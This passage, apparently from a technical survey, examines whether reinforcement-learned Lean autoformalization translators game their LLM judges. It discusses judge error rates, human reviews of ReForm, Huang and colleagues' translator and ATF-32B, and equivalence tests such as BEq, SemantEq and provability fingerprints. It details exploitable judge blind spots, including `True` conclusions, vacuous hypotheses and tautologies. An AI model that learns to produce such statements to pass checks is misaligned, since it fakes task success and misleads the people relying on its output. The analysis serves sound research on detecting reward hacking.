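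On ConsistencyCheck, Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest accuracy, 85.8%. Qwen3-235B-A22B reached 82.9%, GPT-5 82.5%, and CriticLean-14B, which ReForm uses as its reward judge, 79.1%. Given the two benchmarks' error rates, about 26% of the items are wrong, so a judge that accepted everything would score about 74%.

Accuracy also does not show how often a judge accepts wrong statements, which matters when the judge supplies the reward. Gemini had the best overall score, three points above GPT-5, but its precision, recall and accuracy together imply that it accepted about 37% of the wrong statements. GPT-5's imply about 18%, although GPT-5 also rejected more of the correct ones. The published numbers do not fit together exactly, and if 26% of the items are wrong, these figures rise to 51% and 30%.

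### Newer judges and stronger translators

Zhang and colleagues compared judges with human reviewers on outputs from current systems. Their rule accepts a statement if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. On 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, this rule agreed with the majority of three blinded reviewers in 54 cases (91.5%). LeanScorer agreed in 45 (76.3%), and in 11 of the other 14 it rejected a translation that the reviewers considered faithful.

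High agreement was easy to reach because most of Aristotle's translations were good. The counts imply that only six of those that compiled were unfaithful. The two-judge rule accepted two of the six, and LeanScorer accepted three. A larger sample comes from an agent that Zhang and colleagues built from GPT-5.2 and several tools. Reviewers confirmed 54 of the rule's 67 rejections, and an expert found 3 errors in a sample of 70 accepted outputs. Extrapolating from that sample to all 131 accepted outputs suggests that the rule accepts about 9% of unfaithful statements and rejects about 9% of faithful ones.

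One of the agent's translations shows how a judge can miss an error. In the original, a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version has almost the same wording, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample. Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, so people miss such errors too.

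As translators improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections are its own mistakes. Let e be the share of compiling outputs that are unfaithful, m the share of those that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful outputs that it rejects. The proportion of rejections that identify real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

With m = f = 10%, this is 79% for a translator whose compiling outputs are wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% for one that is wrong 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found something close to the second case when GPT-5.2 graded GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Two newer models reviewed GPT-5.2's 54 rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. But one reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5 itself, and the review procedure had missed about one in six errors on human-labelled examples. Firmer evidence comes from nine pairs of statements that GPT-5.2 graded differently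 but Lean proved equivalent.

During GRPO, such false rejections would be harmful late in training. If seven of eight outputs pass and the judge wrongly rejects the eighth, that output receives an advantage of −2.65. Repeated over many problems, this would push the translator toward encodings that the judge accepts and away from others that are equally faithful.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) requires a judge to link each phrase of the English to the matching Lean code and label every link as faithful or not. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at finding defects, found every defect in 34.3% of the unfaithful items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. A judge used in a reward needs to find only one defect to reject a statement, so these figures do not measure how often it would accept an unfaithful one. They matter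 more for translators that revise their drafts using a judge's critique, because a critique that lists one of three defects leads to a draft that still has the other two.

Missing context also causes errors. One ProofNet exercise concerns a vector space V, and its textbook says earlier that the scalars may be real or complex. The Lean version allows only complex scalars, and nobody can tell from the exercise alone whether this is wrong. When Feng and colleagues withheld the context, the best model recognized only 28.2% of the undecidable items and gave a definite verdict on most of the others. A judge faces the same difficulty with much training data, where textbook problems appear without the surrounding pages.

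### Why average accuracy does not limit gaming

A judge's accuracy is an average over the errors in a test set, while reinforcement learning changes which errors occur. Suppose a judge accepts 50 of 1,000 unfaithful test statements, or 5%. Twenty of the 1,000 share one defect, such as a hypothesis that nothing satisfies, and the judge accepts 16 of these, or 80%. It accepts 34 of the other 980, or 3.5%. The weakness hardly affects the average because the defect is rare in the test set.

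Suppose a translator trains on the product of the compiler check and this judge's verdict. Its genuine attempts compile 60% of the time, and 70% of those that compile are faithful. The judge accepts 85% of the faithful ones and 3.5% of the unfaithful ones, so the expected reward is 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.035) = 0.36. A statement with the special defect is simple enough to compile 95% of the time, and the judge accepts it 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, more than twice as much.

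If the translator writes the defective pattern in 1% of its outputs, about 4% of all rewards go to unfaithful statements. If training raises the pattern's share to 50%, that figure rises to 68%. The same judge would still reject 95% of the unfaithful statements in the original test.

Such a pattern can spread if the translator sometimes writes it and it works on many problems, as the copied wording did in Huang and colleagues' judge-only experiment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 75% of that translator's outputs, although it accepts 20% of altered ProofNet statements. LeanScorer may have a similar weakness, since Yu and colleagues report that it occasionally passed statements whose conclusion was just `True`.

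*ReForm* argues that its gains are too large to be evaluation noise. It puts its 14.4-point lead on PutnamBench at 2.5 standard deviations, given the judge's error rate. This is a fair answer to the worry that the judge's random mistakes favored one translator. It does not address errors that a translator learned to make because the judge accepts them, which do not average out over more problems.

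### Which test items resemble training

Test items made by deliberately altering good statements are the least like the outputs a judge scores during training, because each differs from a good statement in only one way. Translators' own errors are closer to those outputs early in training. After many rounds of selection by the judge, the remaining errors are increasingly ones it fails to detect. The most relevant test items would therefore be outputs of the trained translator, labelled by people.

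A cheaper check is to have other judges grade the same outputs. If a translator has learned to exploit its training judge in particular, that judge should rate it unusually well. Huang and colleagues compared a translator trained against DeepSeek-V3 with RAutoformalizer, an earlier translator fine-tuned on 243,000 pairs. The figures are the shares of ProofNet problems for which one output passed both checks:

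| Judge used for grading | Trained against DeepSeek-V3 | RAutoformalizer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.7% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8% | 19.7% |

DeepSeek-V3, the judge used in training, gave the trained translator the lowest score of the three judges, which is evidence against the translator having learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3 specifically. On the 1,000 textbook problems, the trained translator led by 2.4 points according to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but by only 0.3 points, or three problems, according to DeepSeek-V3.

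ReForm's results are similar. Averaged over four benchmarks, its 8-billion-parameter translator scored 70.3% with the training judge, CriticLean-14B, and 64.3% with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a gap of 6.0 points. But the gap was 6.4 points for Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, which ReForm used only as a baseline, so CriticLean-14B seems to be more lenient in general.

Comparing judges in this way can detect only errors that one judge accepts more often than the others. Guo and colleagues' two judges wrongly accepted mostly the same translations, and a translator that learned to make the kinds of errors both missed would score well with all the judges.

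## Reviews of what trained translators write

The extreme shortcuts from the ablations, outputting `False` and copying the English, each fail one of the two checks. A translator trained on both checks could still learn subtler errors that pass both. Detecting such errors requires people to read the outputs or a judge not used in training to grade them. Three groups have published human reviews, and several have compared judges.

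### What would show gaming

A translator is gaming the judge when, over the course of training, the judge accepts more and more of its outputs while the share that people consider faithful stays flat or falls. An unfaithful statement that passes both checks is not evidence of gaming on its own, because every translator makes errors and every judge misses some.

Let H be the share of compiling outputs that are faithful, a the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and r the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is J = H(1 − r) + (1 − H)a, so it exceeds the true share by

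$$J - H = a - (a + r)H$$

Suppose a is 20%, r is 10%, and 40% of the outputs are faithful before training. The judge then passes 48%. If training raises the faithful share to 60%, the judge passes 62%, and the excess falls from 8 points to 2. If instead the faithful share stays at 40% but the translator learns to make errors that the judge accepts half the time, the judge passes 66%, and the excess grows to 26 points. The judge's pass rate rises by a similar amount in both cases, so the excess is needed to tell them apart. With fixed error rates, the excess shrinks as a translator improves, so even a constant excess is a mild warning sign.

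A growing gap between the number of outputs that compile and the number also judged consistent is weaker evidence, because the gap can grow without any training. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages while it translated their 227 university-level statements. The number of compiling outputs rose from 54 to 203, and the number that two judges also accepted rose from 45 to 127. The gap therefore grew from 9 statements to 76, and the share of compiling outputs that the judges accepted fell from 83% to 63%. GPT-5.2 did not receive the judges' verdicts, so it could not learn their weaknesses.

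The best evidence would be human ratings of outputs from several points in one training run, but no group seems to have published such a series for a Lean translator. The nearest substitute is a pair of curves in *ReForm*. Over 400 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.47, and the share of PutnamBench outputs that compiled and passed Qwen3-235B's check rose from 47% to 57%. CriticLean-14B determined the reward for the final statement, so the check by a different model confirms at least part of the improvement. However, Qwen3-235B also graded the critiques during training, so its check was not fully independent.

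### Defects in the outputs

Some translations state every part of a problem as a hypothesis and then claim only `True`, a proposition that holds trivially. Applied to the miniF2F problem about 2^x · 3^y = 1296, the pattern would look like this (a constructed example):

```
theorem amc12b_2004_p3 (x y : ℕ)
  (h₀ : 2 ^ x * 3 ^ y = 1296)
  (h₁ : x + y = 8) : True := by sorry
```

The claim that x + y = 8 has moved from the conclusion into the hypothesis `h₁`, so nothing remains to prove. Yu and colleagues found statements of this kind in the output of their own translator, Mathesis-Autoformalizer, and of Kimina-Autoformalizer. Some passed LeanScorer, which Yu and colleagues think happened because all the conditions and conclusions were present. In the example, LeanScorer's part-by-part comparison would find both the equation and the claim about the sum, and it could rate both as perfect matches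 even though the claim is in the wrong place.

This comes closer to gaming than the other published examples, since the statement compiles, contains no mathematics to prove and can satisfy a careful judge. However, Mathesis was trained from Kimina-Autoformalizer, so the pattern may have existed before the reinforcement learning. A rise in such statements during GRPO would suggest gaming, while a constant rate would suggest that Mathesis inherited the pattern, but Yu and colleagues give no counts for either translator. LeanScorer was not part of the reward, so its mistakes do not show how often the training judge accepted these statements. Yu and colleagues excluded them from their tests of complete proofs, but do not mention removing them from the translation scores.

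The defective outputs that Su and colleagues print differ in that their judge caught them. It gave a score of 0.0 to the tautology n² − n + 2 = n² − n + 2, which replaced the problem about great circles. Another problem is to show that, for any sequence of positive numbers a_n, the limit superior of n((1 + a_{n+1})/a_n − 1), roughly the largest value that the expression keeps returning to, is at least 1. The translation instead uses Mathlib's `Filter.Tendsto` to state that the expression converges to 1, which is much stronger and false. If every a_n is 1, the expression equals n and grows without limit. The judge gave this statement 0.1. The explanation printed with the score mentions the false convergence and the omission of the problem's second part, that no constant larger than 1 would work, but it does not mention a missing pair of brackets. The code contains `1 + a (n + 1) / a n`, which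 Lean reads as 1 + (a_{n+1}/a_n) because it divides before it adds, while the problem has (1 + a_{n+1})/a_n.

In a third example, the translation weakens the claim. The problem defines S as the set of all numbers 2^m · 3^n with m and n integers, and the task is to prove that S is dense in the positive reals, meaning that elements of S come arbitrarily close to every positive number. The translation requires only that some element lie between x/2 and 2x, and it restricts the exponents to natural numbers, which makes 1 the smallest element. If x ranges over all positive reals, even the weakened claim is false, because no element lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The judge gave this translation a score of 0.1 as well.

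The translation that left out "exactly one" from the problem about a set of rationals received 0.5. In their tests, Su and colleagues count an output as correct only if it scores at least 0.7, so all four examples fail. During training, however, the score is the reward, so a translation that omits this condition receives half the reward of a perfect one. GRPO makes such a translation more likely whenever the rest of the group scores lower, so partial credit can reinforce the error even though the judge detected it.

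All four examples received low or middling scores, so they cannot show which errors the judge misses. One came from a model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and Su and colleagues do not identify the models that wrote the other three, so the examples cannot show that GRPO caused these defects.

Translators trained without rewards from a judge make similar errors. Zhang and colleagues tested seven systems that translate in one attempt, including the general models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the fine-tuned translator Herald, Kimina-Autoformalizer, and StepFun-Formalizer, whose GRPO reward came from the equivalence test BEq. The judges rejected 145 outputs that compiled, and two newer models reviewed these and classified 132 as real translation errors. The errors included tautologies, `True` in place of a conclusion, and hypotheses that nothing satisfies. Zhang and colleagues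 pool the errors across the seven systems, so their results do not show whether one kind of training produces more of them.

One otherwise serious translation by the tool-using GPT-5.2 agent contains a vacuous condition. The original theorem says that an analytic function g on a domain has a logarithm if and only if g is never zero and takes every loop in the domain to a loop that can be shrunk to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version says that for every loop γ there exists a loop γ₀ with a suitable property, but that property does not depend on γ, and a loop that stays at one point always satisfies it. The loop condition therefore holds for every g, and the theorem implies that any analytic function without zeros has a logarithm. The function g(z) = z on the plane without the origin is a counterexample. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each gave the translation 4 out of 10, and the three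 human reviewers gave it 5, 4 and 3.

### Human review of a translator trained without references

Huang and colleagues tested most directly for gaming. They manually reviewed outputs from their GRPO-trained translator and from RAutoformalizer, which had only supervised fine-tuning. The percentages cover statements that had already compiled.

| Translator | Accepted by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accepted by people | Excess |
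|---|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer (fine-tuned) | 37.4% | 25.0% | 12.4 points |
| Huang and colleagues' translator (GRPO) | 50.4% | 38.8% | 11.6 points |

The judge's scores were too high for both translators by about the same amount, and Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking. Human ratings also rose by nearly 14 points, so the higher judge score reflects at least some real difference in quality.

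The small sample makes this conclusion weaker than the nearly equal excesses suggest. Huang and colleagues describe the sample as 100 outputs per translator, but percentages such as 37.4% and 38.8% can't come from exactly 100 outputs. With about 100 each, the difference between the two excesses has a sampling error of roughly 9 to 14 points either way, depending on how often the judge and the reviewers disagreed. The review could therefore have missed a moderate amount of gaming.

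Equal excesses are also not quite what a real improvement in translation should produce. In Huang and colleagues' test of judges, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejected 21% of ProofNet's reference translations. If it rejected faithful outputs at the same rate here, the formula implies that it accepted 24% of RAutoformalizer's unfaithful outputs. With the same two error rates, its excess for the GRPO translator should have been about 6 points. To produce the observed 11.6 points, it would have had to accept 33% of that translator's unfaithful outputs. The rise from 24% to 33% is well within the sampling error, so it is not evidence of gaming, but the data do not show that the error rate was constant either.

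Huang and colleagues trained mainly with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, but this comparison uses their evaluation judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An error that only DeepSeek-V3 overlooks would lower the human score without raising Qwen's, so the excess in the table would not reveal it. Detecting that kind of gaming would require having DeepSeek-V3 grade the same statements that people reviewed.

### Human review of ReForm's translator

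*ReForm* reports a larger review of the 8-billion-parameter translator's outputs on the test sets of miniF2F (244 problems) and ProofNet (186 problems). People counted an output as correct only if it compiled and was faithful. For the last two columns, a model applied the same standard.

| Test set | People | CriticLean-14B (training judge) | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 86.1% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
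| ProofNet | 69.4% | 69.4% | 65.6% |

The paper compares the human figures with those from Qwen3-235B and describes them as closely aligned. The comparison with CriticLean-14B is more relevant to reward gaming, because that judge determined the main reward. On ProofNet, CriticLean-14B accepted as many outputs as people did, although not necessarily the same ones. On miniF2F, it accepted 225 and people accepted 210.

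The miniF2F counts give a lower limit on the judge's errors. Lean accepted 240 outputs, 30 of which were unfaithful. CriticLean-14B rejected only 15 of the 240, so it accepted at least 15 of the unfaithful statements.

Accepting half of the translator's errors is a high error rate, but it may be normal for this judge. *ReForm*'s test of judges on human-written statements implies that CriticLean-14B accepts between 34% and 59% of the wrong ones, depending on which published figures are used. The translator could therefore have gotten half of its errors past the judge without learning to exploit a weakness in it. A firmer answer would require human ratings of the same model before reinforcement learning, or of another translator, and the review includes neither.

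The human ratings show that the translator is good. If the reviewers used the same standard the team used to check the benchmarks, the translator's outputs were faithful more often than the human-written statements, of which 83.6% were faithful on miniF2F and 61.5% on ProofNet.

### Human review of a translator that consults its judges

Guo and colleagues reviewed four translators, including their own ATF-32B, which submits its drafts to two judges while it writes. Three experts rated outputs for 100 problems from each benchmark, and the majority decided. The judges' pass rates are averages over 16 outputs per problem on the whole benchmark. Each cell gives the judges' pass rate, then the experts'.

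| Translator | FormalMATH-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 64.8% / 70% | 46.0% / 59% | 14.0% / 7% |
| StepFun-Formalizer-32B | 73.1% / 75% | 49.7% / 57% | 25.5% / 18% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 85.4% / 92% | 79.7% / 81% | 36.3% / 22% |
| ATF-32B | 94.5% / 95% | 89.8% / 85% | 65.4% / 49% |

The experts confirmed that ATF-32B is the best of the four translators on every benchmark. On FormalMATH-Lite, they accepted more outputs from each translator than the judges did, as expected, since the pair of judges rejects many faithful statements. On CombiBench, however, they accepted far fewer outputs than the judges did.

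On all three benchmarks, the judges' pass rate minus the experts' pass rate was higher for ATF-32B than for any other translator. Gaming could explain this, but so could the false approvals that come from resubmitting drafts.

Experts reviewed 100 outputs by Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B on CombiBench. Of these, 60 compiled and 22 were faithful, leaving 38 that compiled but were unfaithful. The judges' pass rate was about 14 points above the experts', so the judges must have accepted at least about 38% of these unfaithful statements. For ATF-32B, the same calculation gives 41 unfaithful statements, a 16-point gap and a rate of at least 40%. The two rates are nearly equal, although Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B does not use these judges. The minimum rates for the weaker StepFun and Kimina translators are lower, at 21% and 13%, possibly because better translators make fewer obvious mistakes, so their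 remaining errors are harder to detect.

Expert iteration kept only ATF-32B outputs that both judges had accepted, so it could have taught the model to write statements that these judges tend to accept. If so, the judges should accept a growing share of its compiling outputs even when the model runs without tools and so cannot consult them. On CombiBench, this share was 46% after the first training stage, 47% after expert iteration and 47% after DPO. It rose from 81% to 84% on FormalMATH-Lite and from 77% to 82% on ProverBench, but these increases could be ordinary improvement.

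The review process probably brought the experts' verdicts closer to the judges', because each expert saw the judges' verdict along with the problem and the Lean statement, could read the judges' explanation, and could ask Claude 4 for help. Readers can stop looking for errors when a confident explanation says that every element matches, and Guo and colleagues printed the impossible tea-party hypothesis as a success. Their reported correlation of 0.746 between the judges' and experts' verdicts may therefore be too high, and the true number of faithful CombiBench outputs could be below 49. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the judges' grades from their reviewers.

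### Grading with a different judge

Another way to check for gaming is to compare a translator with its rivals using a different judge from the one used in training. If the translator's lead depends on the training judge's weaknesses, it should shrink.

*ReForm* makes this comparison, but it presents the CriticLean-14B scores as an independent check, even though CriticLean-14B supplied the reward for final statements. The Qwen3-235B scores, which the paper uses as its main results, are more independent. The table shows by how many percentage points ReForm's 8-billion-parameter translator leads Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B.

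| Test set | Problems | CriticLean-14B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 244 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| ProofNet | 186 | 14.6 | 18.3 |
| PutnamBench | 644 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Average | | 18.0 | 14.8 |

ReForm's average lead over Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B is 3.2 points larger under CriticLean-14B, the judge used in training, than under Qwen3-235B. That is what we would expect if ReForm had learned to game its training judge. But the whole difference comes from four AIME 2025 problems. CriticLean-14B accepted 18 of ReForm's 30 AIME outputs and Qwen3-235B accepted 14, while each judge accepted 8 of Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B's. Four problems can shift the average this much because it gives AIME 2025 the same weight as PutnamBench, which has more than twenty times as many problems. Without AIME, the average lead is 12.9 points under CriticLean-14B and 13.1 under Qwen3-235B.

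PutnamBench is large enough to take seriously, and ReForm's lead over Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B there is 4.4 points larger under CriticLean-14B, the training judge, than under Qwen3-235B. About half of that difference comes from ReForm scoring 2.3 points higher under CriticLean-14B, and the rest comes from Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B scoring lower. The larger Goedel translator scores 2.9 points higher under CriticLean-14B, a slightly bigger gain than ReForm's. Among the 32-billion-parameter versions, ReForm's average lead is 16.7 points under CriticLean-14B and 22.6 under Qwen3-235B, the opposite of what we would expect if ReForm had learned to game its training judge. These scores show no consistent advantage for ReForm under the training judge.

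Huang and colleagues' experiment with a smaller training judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supports the same conclusion. The translator trained with this judge outperformed the one trained with DeepSeek-V3 only when each had one attempt, and it did worse with sixteen. The results with eight attempts resemble those with sixteen. The Qwen-trained translator produced a compiling output for more problems (69.8% against 62.2%), but Qwen accepted a smaller share of the outputs it graded (40% against 48%), so fewer problems passed both tests (27.6% against 29.8%).

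Su and colleagues use one judge, Gemini Flash 3, for both the reward and the test scores, and they acknowledge that they did not compare its verdicts with human ones. Their results still permit a partial check, because a translator that learned to game the judge should have a larger share of its compiling outputs accepted. This share was 66.3% on Gaokao-Formal and 50.2% on PutnamBench after supervised fine-tuning, and 66.2% and 49.3% after GRPO on new problems. The translator's test scores therefore rose because more of its outputs compiled. This check could miss some gaming, since the additional compiling outputs probably belong to harder problems, where faithful translations are rarer, so gaming could have offset a decline in the share.

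In the same experiments, Su and colleagues graded Mathesis and the model it started from, Kimina-Autoformalizer, with Gemini Flash 3, which had no part in training either one. With one attempt per problem, Mathesis's translations passed for 49.8% of Gaokao-Formal problems and Kimina's for 44.6%. On PutnamBench, the figures were 43.0% and 36.8%. These gains would be unlikely if reinforcement learning had taught Mathesis only to satisfy the judge used in its training.

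The size of the improvement is less certain. In Yu and colleagues' test on Gaokao-Formal, GRPO raised the single-attempt score by 24 points, from 21% to 45%, but the gain in Su and colleagues' later test was only 5 points. Compile rates explain much of the difference. Kimina-Autoformalizer compiled on 50% of the problems for Yu and colleagues, but on 84% for Su and colleagues, where Mathesis also reached 84%. Different prompts or Lean versions could have caused this. Because the two models compiled equally often in the later test, the 5-point gain comes entirely from more translations matching the problem's meaning, as judged by Gemini Flash 3 against a reference translation.

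## Proof as a reward and as a test

Several groups have used proofs to reward or test translators, because Lean can check a proof mechanically and no such check exists for a consistency judge's verdict. Some take a trusted Lean version of the same problem and try to prove that it and the translation imply each other. Others give the translation to a theorem prover and treat a successful proof as a sign of quality. The first method rejects many good translations. The second favors statements that are easy to prove, including some that are easy because they are mistranslated.

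### Deriving two statements from each other

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2025) introduced Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence (BEq). Two statements pass if Lean can derive each from the other with a restricted set of tactics, the commands that build Lean proofs. Without the restriction, any two theorems would pass. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) gives the example of the theorems that 5 is prime and √2 is irrational. Mathlib proves both, so a prover can "derive" either one from the other by ignoring the assumption.

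The original BEq first tries the `exact?` tactic, then uses a language model limited to eleven tactics. Liu and colleagues report that on 200 sampled translations it was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for earlier metrics, and accepted no wrong translation.

Wu and colleagues, who trained StepFun-Formalizer, kept only `exact?`. On 320 translations, the language model had found just three more matches, and it took 12 minutes on eight GPUs instead of 3 minutes on ordinary processors. Their reward works as follows:

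1. Put the reference statement in a Lean file with `sorry` as its proof, so that Lean treats it as established.
2. Put the translation below it with `exact?` as its proof. This tactic looks for one theorem that gives the goal directly and fills in that theorem's conditions from the available hypotheses.
3. Check that Lean accepts the result and that the proof uses the reference.
4. Swap the two statements and repeat. The reward is 1 if both directions succeed and 0 otherwise.

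Here is a constructed example with the miniF2F problem about 2^x · 3^y = 1296. The translation renames the variables and introduces them in the opposite order:

```
theorem ref (x y : ℕ)
  (h₀ : 2 ^ x * 3 ^ y = 1296) : x + y = 8 := by sorry

theorem cand (b a : ℕ)
  (h : 2 ^ a * 3 ^ b = 1296) : a + b = 8 := by exact?
```

The tactic finds the proof `exact ref a b h`. In the other direction it finds `exact cand y x h₀`, so the translation earns 1.

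Now suppose the translator follows the English more closely and includes the word "positive", which the miniF2F reference leaves out:

```
theorem cand (x y : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y)
  (h : 2 ^ x * 3 ^ y = 1296) : x + y = 8
```

The reference still implies this statement. To prove the reference from this statement, `exact?` has to supply proofs that x and y are positive. Both facts follow from the equation, since 1296 is neither a power of 2 nor a power of 3, but proving them takes several steps that `exact?` does not attempt. The translation therefore earns 0 even though the two statements are equivalent.

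The same strictness blocks the shortcuts from the ablation experiments. Anything follows from `False`, but Lean cannot derive `False` from a true reference. The circular translation of the arithmetic-sequence problem also fails, because to use it in a proof of the reference, `exact?` would first have to supply the hypothesis `ha`, which is the claim to be proved.

### Missed translations and faulty references

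This strictness leads to low recall. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) measured BEq on labelled translations. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) measured `exact?` alone and BEq+, a stronger variant that replaces the language model with a fixed list of proof strategies.

| Test | Problems | Correct translations in the test | Precision | Recall |
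|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEq | miniF2F | 122 | 98% | 47% |
| BEq | ProofNet | 49 | 100% | 16% |
| `exact?` alone | ProofNet | 1,142 | 100% | 31% |
| BEq+ | ProofNet | 1,142 | 98% | 48% |

The two ProofNet tests use different translations, which probably explains why the full BEq did worse than `exact?` alone.

During training, the faithful translations that BEq misses tend to be those written least like the reference. Suppose all eight outputs for a problem are faithful, but only three are close enough to the reference for `exact?` to prove them equivalent. Those three receive an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77, so the translator learns to write in the style of the reference. This doesn't harm the meaning of the translations, but a rising BEq score can reflect better translations, closer imitation of the reference style, or both.

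BEq+ can also understate real improvement. When Poiroux and colleagues took 50 samples from GPT-4o and selected among those that compiled, human-rated accuracy on a corrected ProofNet rose from 31.0% to 45.1%, but the BEq+ score rose only from 18.5% to 23.4%. Across 65 combinations of model and method, BEq+ still correlated with human-rated accuracy at 0.97, compared with 0.66 for the compile rate. BEq+ therefore ranks systems well, although none of these systems had trained on it.

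The test also needs a correct reference for every problem. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 Lean 4 statements. Feng and colleagues note that experts have since corrected the ProofNet reference that allowed only complex scalars. A translation that also covers real scalars would fail against the old version, because Lean cannot derive the general theorem from the complex case, while a translation with the same mistake as the reference would pass. Wu and colleagues' training data include ProofNet, so their reward may have reinforced some such errors.

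### Proofs that ignore the assumption

More powerful tactics accept more correct translations, but they also make it easier to prove one statement without using the other. Li and colleagues give an example where BEq+ fails for this reason. An exercise in Rudin's analysis textbook asks for a proof that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighborhoods. One translation assumes that the sets are disjoint, written `A ∩ B = ∅`, and concludes only `Disjoint A B`, which restates the hypothesis. BEq+ accepts it anyway, because the tactics can prove the reference from the real theorem, already in Mathlib, and the translation from its own hypothesis. A reward based on BEq+ could therefore reinforce vacuous statements on textbook exercises that Mathlib already covers.

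Li and colleagues' remedy, SemantEq, limits the steps a proof may use to get from one statement to the other. A proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite with equations and equivalences from Mathlib, change variables, or weaken the statement, for example by dropping part of a conclusion. Each statement must be provable from the other using only these steps. SemantEq inspects the finished proof that Lean checks, not the commands that produced it. It also reruns the proof without the assumed statement to see whether the proof needed it.

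On 1,303 ProofNet translations, SemantEq's automatic search accepted 51.4% of the correct ones and no wrong ones. BEq+ accepted 48.8% of the correct ones and 8 wrong ones. Li and colleagues then reviewed the labels and changed 102 from correct to incorrect, which raised the share of correct translations accepted to 65.6% for SemantEq and 61.8% for BEq+. They had picked out 88 of those 102 partly because their own programs did not accept them, so the relabeling somewhat favors SemantEq. However, BEq+ gained almost as much, and SemantEq ranked higher both before and after the change.

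The difference is larger on 100 nonequivalent pairs that Li and colleagues assembled to test their checks. BEq+ accepted 54, including 13 of the 14 pairs in which the second statement was an unrelated true fact. SemantEq accepted none. These results show what a translator could learn to exploit, but not how often the weakness arises in ordinary translations, because many of the pairs were built to exploit it.

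A language model can find proofs that the automatic search misses. When a prompt asked GPT-5.6 Sol for proofs that used the assumption, SemantEq's audit accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81%), compared with 266 for the automatic search. With prompts that asked for any compiling proof, the model proved both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 nonequivalent pairs. Compilation alone would therefore have been a poor test, but the audit rejected all of these pairs.

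SemantEq still needs a trusted reference and rejects about a fifth of equivalent pairs in its best configuration. Li and colleagues tested it only as a judge. Training a translator on it for thousands of steps would be much more likely to expose gaps in its rules than one session of proof writing per pair was.

### Probes instead of a reference

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the English problem. A language model writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from the problem, along with special cases and stronger versions. A second model translates the probes into Lean. Lean's tactics then run for up to 30 seconds on each probe to try to prove a logical link between it and the problem's Lean translation. The test compares the pattern of successes and failures, called a provability fingerprint, with the expected pattern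 to give a score from 0 to 1.

At a setting that wrongly flagged 3% of faithful statements, the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful ones, and a language-model judge caught 63.3%. The unfaithful statements came from mechanical rules, such as swapping quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis, and the probes target the same kinds of change. A harder test used 384 outputs of a real translator. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the fingerprints agreed with experts at 0.77 and the judge at 0.58, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

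Mohammad and Sheikh also used the score to guide a translator. The translator wrote four candidates, and the program kept the one with the highest score. If all four scored poorly, the program returned a failed probe as a hint for another attempt. This cut the share of unfaithful outputs from 19.4% to 10.3%. When the program chose the best candidate without giving hints, the share leveled off at about 14%, so much of the improvement came from the hints. The score could serve as a reward in GRPO, but the experiment never changed the translator's parameters, so it does not show how a translator trained on the score would behave.

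The fingerprints have the same logical problem as unrestricted equivalence. The extreme value theorem states that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set K attains a maximum: some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Mohammad and Sheikh give this unfaithful version, with the quantifiers swapped:

```
theorem evt_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
  (hne : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
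  ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The swapped version is trivial, since x can be y itself. Both it and the real theorem are true, so in principle each implies the other and they have the same consequences. Under Mohammad and Sheikh's definition, which equates faithfulness with provable equivalence, the swapped version counts as faithful. The fingerprints of the two statements can differ only when the tactics run out of time. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of their false alarms on real outputs to unfinished proofs and expect stronger provers to help. But a stronger prover would also prove more probes without using the translation, which would hide real errors.

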